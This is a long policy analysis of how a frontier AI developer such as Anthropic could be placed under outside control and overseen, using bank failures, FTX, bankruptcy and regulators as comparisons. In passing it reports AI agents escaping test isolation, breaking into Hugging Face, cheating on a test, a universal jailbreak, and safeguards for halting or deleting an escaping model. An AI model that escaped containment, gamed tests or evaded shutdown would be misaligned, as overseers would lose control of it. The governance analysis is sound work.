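The Federal Reserve regularly examined Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, which are official notices of faults a bank is supposed to fix. Similar banks had about a third as many.

The Fed's own review, published in April 2023 by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. When they found problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them. They rated its management satisfactory for years while repeatedly noting weaknesses in how it handled risk. They lowered that rating in 2022 and were preparing to lower the one for interest-rate risk when the bank collapsed.

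According to Barr, managers did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. When the bank's models showed a growing danger from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the danger.

Barr had been in the job for about eight months when the bank failed. His review put part of the blame on looser rules and a less assertive style that he had inherited, a conclusion that suited him. But it also criticized the examiners for being slow, and that criticism is more believable because it concerned his own staff and covered some of his own time in charge.

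This is a discouraging precedent for AI developers. Bank examiners had legal access to everything, decades of experience and a danger they could calculate in a spreadsheet, yet they still acted too late. The FDIC's procedure worked well once someone used it, but it provided no way to determine when to start.

### FTX, where nobody was ready

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, with about a million creditors and no American regulator in charge of the whole group. When customers discovered in November 2022 that their money was missing, no official had the power to replace its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, so his lawyers had to persuade him to step down. Early on 11 November he signed control over to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies who had managed what was left of Enron. Ray put FTX into bankruptcy the same day, and Bankman-Fried soon said he regretted signing.

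Six days later, Ray told the Delaware bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that in 40 years of this work he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX had no reliable list of its bank accounts or employees. Managers had approved payments with emojis in a chat, and many of their messages had been deleted automatically. The company used an unsecured group email account to access its private keys, the secret codes that let the holder spend its cryptocurrency.

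Private keys are the closest precedent for model weights, because whoever has a copy has the asset. Ray had legal authority from Friday morning, but during the first weekend he still had to secure the assets before thieves or a rival successor took them. Within a day of his appointment, someone had taken at least $372 million in cryptocurrency. The Bahamian securities regulator moved other assets into its own digital wallet, saying it was protecting them, and Ray's lawyers accused it of acting without authority. By the time of his declaration, Ray had secured about $740 million.

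Ray's team eventually recovered enough to offer nearly all customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the filing, in part by selling a stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024. This was a good result for the creditors, but most waited more than two years for their money, and their claims were valued at November 2022 prices, which were very low.

### A developer's board resigns on a Friday

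Suppose all seven of Anthropic's directors resign at once. The trust and the founders could probably fill the board again within hours. An outside manager would be necessary only if the trust and founders couldn't act, or if the directors had resigned because of their conduct.

No federal official could appoint an outside manager for an AI developer. The FDIC can take over banks and certain other financial groups, but its power over non-banks extends only to a "covered financial company", according to the statute's text on GovInfo. An AI developer is not one, even if many banks use its models.

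Bankruptcy isn't a reliable way to put a company under an outside manager either. A company needs its board's approval to file, so an empty board would make filing difficult. Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, but generally only if it has stopped paying its debts, and Anthropic would have more than $100 billion in the bank. Even a properly approved filing might fail. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware threw out the bankruptcy of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress.

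That leaves Delaware's Court of Chancery, which can order an election or, in narrower circumstances, appoint a custodian. The FDIC would have finished in a weekend, but a manager would arrive some days after that at best.

#### The passwords and the weights

When the FDIC closes a bank, it collects the keys and the loan files. A thief who copied a loan file would gain little because the borrower still owes the money to the bank, but someone who copied an AI model's weights could run the model. The weights also aren't all in the company's buildings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists SpaceX's AI unit, along with Google and Amazon, among Anthropic's computing suppliers, with commitments of up to $120.5 billion. A new manager would therefore depend on three companies that compete with Anthropic in AI, and would need each of them to confirm in writing, on the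 first evening, whose instructions it will accept.

A bank also closes over the weekend, which gives the receiver time to balance the books, but a developer's agents keep working, so the manager would have to decide immediately what to stop. The bridge bank is a reasonable model for that decision because it separates the part that customers depend on from the part nobody yet understands. At a developer, the manager would keep released models available while freezing training runs, unreleased models and agents used inside the company.

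An outside manager who distrusted Anthropic's models would find it awkward to stop staff from using them. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Without it, about 5,300 people would have to run the company without the tool that does most of their programming.

#### The staff

The FDIC's offer of extra pay for 45 days worked at Silicon Valley Bank partly because the staff had few better options that weekend. Researchers at a frontier developer would have several better options by Saturday morning. They also hold much of their wealth in company shares. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, and in a bank receivership shareholders come last and usually get nothing. A receiver who used the FDIC's powers in the normal way could, within a week, lose the people who understand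 the models.

A conservator has a better chance of keeping employees, since the company's shares survive and may recover. The manager could also promise bonuses for staying, but would probably have to announce them before competitors made offers.

### What 90 days would cost

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November allows a rough estimate of its costs. Financial Express reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so costs came to about $17.5 billion in 92 days. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) adds that computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, and that roughly $2 billion of the total was a non-cash charge for matching donations. The company's adjusted figures exclude that charge and, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), pay in shares. They imply costs of about $14.5 billion.

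For comparison, the FDIC's insurance fund held $163.5 billion on 30 September (Shah, 2026, *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*).

| Costs included | 90 days, in billions | Share of the bank insurance fund |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | $17.1 | 10.5% |
| Without the donation charge | $15.2 | 9.3% |
| Also without pay in shares | $14.1 | 8.6% |
| Computing and infrastructure only | $9.6 | 5.9% |

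Running Anthropic for three months therefore cost almost as much as the FDIC expected to lose on Silicon Valley Bank. The next three months will probably cost more. Sacra puts the company's commitments that fall due in the year after September at $69.8 billion, nearly all for computing, or an average of $17.2 billion every 90 days. If other cash costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the 90-day total would be around $22 billion.

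These are gross costs, whereas the FDIC's $20 billion was a net loss. Revenue would cover nearly all of them if the manager kept selling access to the models. If the manager switched the models off, Anthropic would have to spend its reserves, which were about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would last roughly 18 months at $22 billion a quarter, or more than two years at the third quarter's rate of cash spending. An outside manager at Anthropic would therefore not fail for lack of money in the first 90 days, though one at a developer with smaller reserves could.

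The bank fund couldn't help in any case, because banks pay for it through their premiums and it exists to protect their depositors. It is also small relative to the deposits it insures. Foster (2026) reports in *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter* that its reserve ratio is 1.50%, or $1.50 for every $100 of those deposits.

A developer's savings would not last long if its model had just caused a catastrophe, because the victims would have claims too. Sacra notes that the prospectus warns such liabilities could exceed the company's insurance. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other frontier companies pay the excess, each in proportion to how risky it is. He models this on the state associations that cover an insolvent insurer's policies. The companies would have a financial reason to watch one another, and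 they can judge each other's work better than most officials can.

Friedman's scheme pays victims, while a temporary manager needs money for payroll, but in both cases someone must decide when the money is paid out. Under the simplest rule, the other companies pay only once the responsible company has nothing left, which discourages recklessness. Friedman concedes that this rule might destroy a company that is about to make a safety breakthrough, and leave its staff and assets to less careful buyers. For the same reason, a fund for outside managers should be able to pay before the developer is insolvent.

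### Model weights and safety promises in bankruptcy

If a developer ran out of money, filing for bankruptcy in the United States would give it time, because creditors would have to stop collecting debts and suppliers mostly couldn't cancel contracts over the filing alone. In a reorganisation the existing managers usually stay in control, but a judge can replace them with a trustee if they have committed fraud or grossly mismanaged the company.

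Whoever is in control has to get a good price for the creditors, and the weights may well be the company's most valuable asset. A judge can allow the weights to be sold free of most earlier claims. The buyer would not acquire the company's charter, so a public purpose, a safety committee or a body like Anthropic's trust would remain with the company that sold the weights. Businesses that already had a licence to the technology could usually keep using it.

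Whether a safety promise survives bankruptcy would depend on its legal form. A trustee has to obey state law while running the business, so duties under California's SB 53 would continue. A contractual promise, such as one to give an evaluator access, is weaker because the bankrupt company can often break it and owe damages instead. The evaluator would claim those damages alongside the other creditors, and they would do nothing for safety. A voluntary pledge on a website would not bind a buyer of the weights.

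The best recent comparison is 23andMe, the genetic testing company, which went bankrupt in March 2025 with the DNA data of about 15 million people. More than two dozen states went to court to stop it from selling the data without its customers' consent. That summer, the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit controlled by the company's co-founder, who promised to keep its privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Public pressure and an independent privacy ombudsman got better terms for customers than the creditors needed, but bankruptcy law provides for such an ombudsman in some sales of personal data, not in sales of model weights.

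*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American policy group New Consensus, warns that a foreign adversary could buy a failed developer's weights cheaply. Officials could probably block that, since they can already review foreign acquisitions and can control exports of weights. A sale to another American developer would be harder to stop. It also seems more likely, because competitors have the computers to run the model and the money to bid.

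The most troubling case is a model that nobody should run. Bankruptcy courts have refused to let trustees abandon toxic waste in violation of laws that protect the public. A judge might extend this reasoning to a dangerous model and order it locked away. But creditors would argue against giving up the sale price over a speculative danger, and the judge would have no obvious legal reason to prefer deletion to a sale.

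### Plans for taking over a developer

New Consensus wants to copy the bank procedure for AI. A council of officials would designate developers and computing companies whose sudden failure would harm hospitals, banks or government. A new agency, modelled on the FDIC, could seize a failing designated company, remove its managers and keep its services running. The company would then become a public research institute, and its shareholders would get nothing. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would pay for the scheme, along with premiums that rise with risk.

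Keeping hospitals connected while ownership changes is a sensible aim, and the proposal settles in advance who pays. But it was designed for a financial bubble, so its conversion begins with insolvency or near-insolvency, and a developer with $132 billion and no directors might not qualify. The bank rule about boards with fewer than five members would be a better trigger.

New Consensus proposes letting the agency forbid a failing company to delete its models, overriding any "kill switches". It wants to stop the company's managers from destroying evidence or a public asset, which is a reasonable worry after FTX's disappearing messages. But this power is dangerous because the outside manager may have to destroy a copy of a model that is escaping. An order to preserve weights should let the outside manager make that exception and record why.

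Wiping out the shareholders could also undermine the proposal's plan to keep the staff. The plan calls for salaries close to the private sector's and a ban on mass layoffs, but researchers who had just lost their shares could still leave.

A resolution plan could come sooner than a new agency, because a developer can write one voluntarily. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires don't have to explain how somebody else would take over the company. The FDIC's list of what it collects from a failing bank would be a fairly good model for such a plan.

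| What the FDIC collects from a bank | What an AI developer could prepare |
|---|---|
| General ledger | A register of every copy of the weights and who can move it |
| Deposits | Customers, such as hospitals, whom a sudden stop would endanger |
| Computer systems | The people who can halt training runs and agents, with the date of their last rehearsal |
| Contracts and leases | Computing contracts, and what each supplier may do if control changes |
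| Specialised activities | Unreleased models, and the standing instructions of internal agents |

Silicon Valley Bank had a long plan that went unused. A developer's plan should be short, because a new manager will read perhaps ten pages on the first night. The plan would also help a thief, so the developer should keep the full version offline, with a second copy held by someone outside management, such as a judge's nominee or a state official. The developer should test the plan once a year by giving it to a competent outsider and seeing whether that person can halt a run.

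### How outside control ends

Whoever takes over a developer would probably want to be a conservator, so that the staff keep their shares and nobody has to sell the weights. Bank regulators almost never use conservatorship. Carpenter and Contino cite a count of two banks resolved that way between 1934 and 2005. The largest conservatorship is in housing finance and has gone on for a very long time.

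Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008, as house prices fell, they were near collapse. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 4617*, their regulator could appoint itself conservator or receiver to reorganise them, rehabilitate them or wind them up. The regulator chose conservatorship on the weekend of 6 September and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary ones. Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called the conservatorship a "time out" while politicians decided what to do with the companies.

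The takeover worked in the short run. The mortgage market kept going, and by 2012 both companies were profitable again. But that August the conservator and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all the profits went to the Treasury. This stopped the companies from building up the capital they needed to leave conservatorship. By 2019 they had paid the government roughly $300 billion after receiving about $191 billion in support, but they still owed the original amount because the payments counted as dividends.

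The Treasury stopped taking all the companies' profits in stages between 2019 and 2021, but they stayed in conservatorship because Congress never agreed on a replacement and each administration found them useful. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected their main argument, holding that the conservator could act in the public's interest and not only the companies'. In March 2025 the regulator's new director, Bill Pulte, removed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both boards, which made him regulator, conservator and chairman at once. In late 2025, after 17 years, both companies were still in conservatorship while the Trump administration considered selling shares.

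The conservator was free to agree to new terms with another arm of the same government, while the companies had no one independent to bargain for them. Defenders of the arrangement can say that a premature exit might have caused another crisis, and that taxpayers deserved the profit because they took the risk. Both points have some force, but neither justifies giving the conservator that freedom without independent representation for the companies.

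The temptation would be greater with a frontier developer, because a government could use its models for intelligence and war as well as revenue. A law that allowed conservatorship for developers should set a fixed time limit, as with a bridge bank, and the first limit should probably be months instead of years. The law should also forbid the conservator to give the government shares, profits or special access to the models during that time, unless a judge approves. Otherwise the people deciding whether the company is ready to govern itself would benefit from keeping it under conservatorship.

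## Government regulators as the lasting overseer

After a conservator or judge returns control of a developer to its board, an outside overseer still has to monitor it for years. Speed matters less in that job than in the first weekend after the failure. The overseer has to be able to inspect the laboratory, act on what it finds, and keep doing both after the next election. Two bodies in Washington, one in Brussels and one in London already do parts of this work.

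### CAISSI

The US government's centre for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It must also guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, a task that fits poorly with regulating the same companies at home, which it might have to do.

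Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the centre during the Biden administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Any of the five companies can stop sharing its models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out the centre's duties, and that nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to its staff.

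The centre has few staff, but Transformer ranks them among the strongest technical people in Washington. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 80 minutes. A pending bill would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year, which the bill's sponsor calls insufficient.

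The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In a letter described in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked them to reverse the decision. NIST has since published the centre's advice on responding to incidents during training, and a draft guide to evaluations that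 is open for comment until February 2027. Its website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the instruction. But the centre's assessments of the American models it tests seem to be missing.

#### Reporting to the White House

In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits an earlier story in The Information, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In that story, a White House official described a plan to move three of the centre's senior people, who would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The official attributed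 the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Some evidence supports them. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models only days before the June export order, yet Transformer concludes that its findings had little influence on the decision. Testers who brief the people in charge might at least have their findings considered.

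But these officials also told the centre to stop publishing. The new arrangement removes what little separation there was between the people who measure a danger and those who decide whether it is convenient to admit it. If the centre's staff found a serious fault in a model whose developer was on good terms with the president, officials could withhold the finding without anyone outside knowing it existed.

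The centre may not even remain the main evaluator. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the June executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of a classified process for identifying the most capable models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August to keep the details of its vetting scheme from the public. Some of those details would help attackers, and a secret test can still find a dangerous model, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts the testers.

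### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices and can require companies to answer its questions. It made its investigation of AI developers public on 30 September. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

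On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation also covers METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

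The FTC's reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could end without any action. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Reportedly Opens Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic* notes that some investigations do, while earlier cases about computer security led to billions of dollars in settlements. Anthropic has warned investors that this investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

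A settlement's conditions would matter more for oversight than the money. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges over its handling of users' data, and also accepted a 20-year order that required a privacy committee of independent directors and regular checks by an outside assessor. In 2021 the commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. A similar order against a frontier developer could require regular outside checks for two decades, with a fine for each breach. This is probably the nearest thing to lasting oversight that existing federal law offers.

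The Federal Trade Commission's weakness as an overseer is that its role is to protect consumers. It has to show that a company misled them or caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid. A training run that frightens the company's own engineers hasn't yet harmed a customer, so the commission would have to show that the company made a false promise about its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a great deal about their safeguards, which would help the commission make a case, but it would be harder to bring one against a developer that promised less.

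The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. He also said that the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. That reading would help a prosecutor, because it leaves the company no one else to blame. It is less convincing as an explanation of the failure, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to cheat on their test. An order that dealt only with the instructions could leave the faulty isolation in place.

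Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. Very few people share the decision with him. The commission approved an unrelated inquiry in October by a vote of 2–0, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The commissioners also can't easily defy the White House. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court sided with the president over his dismissal of an FTC commissioner. Every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to him, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* by the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026).

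### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest formal powers of any regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

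The percentage is the higher figure for any company with more than €500 million in annual sales, so it would apply to every large developer. Three percent of a year's sales is about eleven days of sales. Because the Act counts the previous financial year, the fine would be an even smaller share of current sales for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Losing the European market would hurt much more, but the training run in California could still go on.

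The office has moved slowly so far. It sent both companies questions in October and received their answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Either date would be at least four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is tolerable for a lasting overseer but too slow to help during a control gap.

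#### The research exemption

Some lawyers think the office has no case, because the AI Act applies to models on the market and exempts research and testing before that. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* summarizes this argument. A Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

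Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader theory, that the escapes could show a failure to assess the risks of internal research. This theory would rest on Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as well as of selling them.

If Article 55 covers development, officials can ask a company how it isolates its agents before anything goes wrong, when the answer is most useful. Under the other theory, the law takes effect only when a model escapes, so the office can't act until containment has already failed.

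The lawyers can reply that Article 55 binds a company only for models it has put on the market, and that an exemption for research would mean little if every company with a product for sale lost it. No court has ruled on this. The Commission's position is strongest if the escaped agents ran on a model that Europeans could already buy. It is weakest for unreleased models, which unfortunately usually include developers' most capable systems.

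American politicians don't control the AI Office's budget or its leaders' jobs, but the office depends on Commissioners who have a trade relationship with the United States to protect. Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The office might face more political pressure over a market ban than over a fine.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a developer to do anything, but it has a record of finding faults, which the AI Office needs. Gadinis recounts that when OpenAI let it test GPT-5.5 before launch, the institute found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects) and published the result.

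Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times CAISSI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press reports that the institute's budget is eight times as large as CAISSI's. The two funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts a loan to CAISSI that the Associated Press leaves out, and both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

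The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found. This comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, who tested Anthropic's safeguards in June and may have reported their findings privately. But the British findings show that a small public body can pay for enough expertise to tell a frontier developer something it didn't know.

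The institute has influence because it is useful. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers share models with it partly because they would rather hear about a flaw from the institute than from an attacker. That motive is reliable in a well-run company, but a captured board, or managers with something to hide, could stop sharing models at any time, and the institute would have no legal remedy.

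### The five tests

| Test | CAISSI | FTC | EU AI Office | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None over developers, per Transformer | Covers unfair or deceptive practices, per Curi | Covers the riskiest models, with fines, per KultureGeek | No direct regulatory powers, per Transformer |
| Working control | Tests under voluntary agreements, per NIST | Can demand documents, per Curi, but runs no systems | Has used only written questions so far, per Bloomberg | Has tested models before launch, per Gadinis, but can't stop one |
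| Competence | Strong but small, per Transformer | Experienced in data security, per Asianet Newsable | Has a panel of outside scientists, per Punto Informatico | Finds flaws that other agencies overlook, per Transformer |
| Independence | Staff report informally to the White House, per Associated Press | Answers to the president, per Gadinis | Free of Washington, but exposed to trade tensions, per Bloomberg | Close to the prime minister, per Transformer |
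| Review and end date | No law sets its duties, per Transformer | Companies can petition to narrow its demands, per National Law Review | No penalty yet for a court to review, per KultureGeek | Gives no orders that need review, per Transformer |

Cooperation could fill some of these gaps. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so British testers could in principle do the work that the AI Office has the right to demand, though either government might refuse.

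Taking working control of a company is harder. All four bodies write to the company and wait for its managers to reply, and none could put anyone in charge if the board had just resigned.

### Rasser's review agency

In June 2026 the US government's testers had no power to act, and the commerce secretary had the power to act but no published finding. Rasser thinks Congress has to solve these two problems separately. If Congress only improved the testers, officials would still turn to export controls whenever the testers found something alarming. Officials could act on a rumour if Congress only created a new emergency power.

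He therefore wants Congress to create a review agency with CAISSI as its technical core, fixed terms for its leaders and a protected budget. He also wants Congress to give the agency a narrow legal power to impose emergency remedies, with time limits and a right to go to court. Congress would write the limits on that power, and judges could enforce them.

New models would normally go through a 30-day review before release, with outside experts confirming the results. If a serious threat appeared suddenly, the agency would respond in three steps.

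1. It carries out an emergency review lasting up to 72 hours.
2. If the threat looks real, it issues a temporary order. The remedy should fit the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call only for a patch and some monitoring.
3. Outside experts check the finding, and the agency publishes or files a written decision within 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses.

In Anthropic's case, any benefit from this timetable would have come mostly from the early review and the milder remedies. Amazon's warning reached the administration on 11 June, so a 72-hour review would have ended on 14 June, two days after the actual order. In that time somebody could have repeated Amazon's demonstration on weaker models, as Anthropic later did, and might have settled for a patch. But if the agency had ordered a full shutdown anyway, the 30-day limit would not have helped, because the actual shutdown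 lasted only 18 days.

The plan is less suited to OpenAI's failure. A review would have begun only if OpenAI's staff had seen a reason to tell the agency. If it had begun with the alert of 27 June, it could have finished on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. A review before release also comes too late for agents that escape during training.

#### Examiners inside the company

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), deals better with that problem. It would cover models that a developer uses only internally, and place a standing team of government examiners over each large developer. It would apply to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, a level that only the largest training runs reach. These companies would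 report every quarter on how far AI had automated their own research, and within four business days of any important change.

ARI also uses 72 hours, but as the time limit on an order to halt a training run. A senior official could issue the order at once, and it would lapse unless the government asked a court to extend it within that time. The official would therefore act before investigating, the reverse of Rasser's plan. If agents are escaping, ARI's approach is clearly better, since a program that can copy itself could spread a long way in 72 hours. If the warning comes from a competitor and may be wrong, Rasser's approach does less damage. A law could allow both and reserve the immediate halt for cases in which the examiners themselves had seen the danger.

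The examiners would be modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank raises some doubt about that model, but ARI's plan gives examiners a safeguard that the bank's supervisors lacked. If the company and the government disagree about whether a safety measure is adequate, development or release stops until they settle the matter. This gives the company a reason to fix the fault quickly, and the examiner no longer needs the courage to escalate. The drawback is that a mistaken examiner could hold up a very expensive training run.

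Neither plan would appoint anyone to run a developer whose board had collapsed, but both could keep the developer's systems switched off while a court or the shareholders found someone.

### Capture and politics

The usual objection to a new agency is that AI companies would capture it, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies, and argues that CAISSI already isn't independent of industry because it works through voluntary agreements.

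Rasser replies that the existing system is the captured one. In June, one company's untested claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. This is a strong argument against leaving things as they are, though it doesn't quite show that an agency would be better. The influence of a few businessmen and advisers changes when the advisers are replaced. An agency whose staff had come from the developers, and hoped to return, could favor the developers for decades. Better pay and a waiting period before examiners can join a developer would help. So would ARI's rule that the government always conducts some examinations itself, so it can catch private inspectors who are too lenient.

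Gadinis raises a harder objection. Rasser relies on fixed terms to protect the agency's leaders, but after *Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss them. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis considers this a fair description of what any federal regulator would become.

Even if a president replaced the agency's head, Rasser's plan would still require an independently confirmed finding to keep a model off the market, and the company could still sue. ARI's version is sturdier because the order ends unless a federal judge, whom a president can't dismiss, extends it.

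But all these protections guard against an agency that does too much, not one that fails to act. If a developer's owner is the president's friend, the agency can decline to open a review, leaving no order to lapse or to challenge in court. When internal oversight has failed, this is the more dangerous kind of politicisation, because the people inside the company have already stopped checking. Congress could reduce the risk by making certain events trigger a review automatically, such as a board losing its quorum or a reported escape. It could also require a signed, written finding whenever the agency decides not to act, with copies sent to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. The finding could still be dishonest, but the official who signed it would be identifiable.

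The Cato Institute worries more about speech. Developing and using AI involves much expression that the First Amendment protects, and no statute limits officials to regulating the dangerous uses. Cato also points out that the FTC intends to treat ideological bias in a model as a deceptive practice while it investigates the same industry over hacking. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the commission during the hacking investigation has a reason to give way on ideological bias.

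A narrow statute would answer much of this, since Cato's complaint is largely about the lack of one, but it would need careful drafting. ARI lists five kinds of risk that a developer must address. Four of them, weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control, have little to do with anyone's opinions. The fifth, harmful manipulation, includes large influence operations, and an official could stretch it to cover a model whose answers the president disliked. Under ARI's plan, regulators can add risks but can't simply remove one that is in the statute, so Congress would have to keep manipulation out of the emergency power from the start. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give a later majority a chance to correct any mistakes.

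Gadinis would bypass the president by giving the job to a private standards board and outside auditors. The president couldn't dismiss them, but they could halt a training run only if a law or contract gave their findings force.

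## Auditors and industry bodies as the lasting overseer

In autumn 2026 the US government adopted a version of private oversight that left frontier developers to check themselves and hire outside auditors to check them again. The auditors' findings had no legal force. President Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

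### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers that each company promised to set up:

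1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

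The first layer covers training as well as released models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so such controls should have applied to them. Banks and listed companies use a similar design, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. But the Accord sets no penalties, auditor qualifications or duty to publish audit findings, and no agency supervises it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

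The Accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
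| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee |

The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who has signed a contract but examined nothing.

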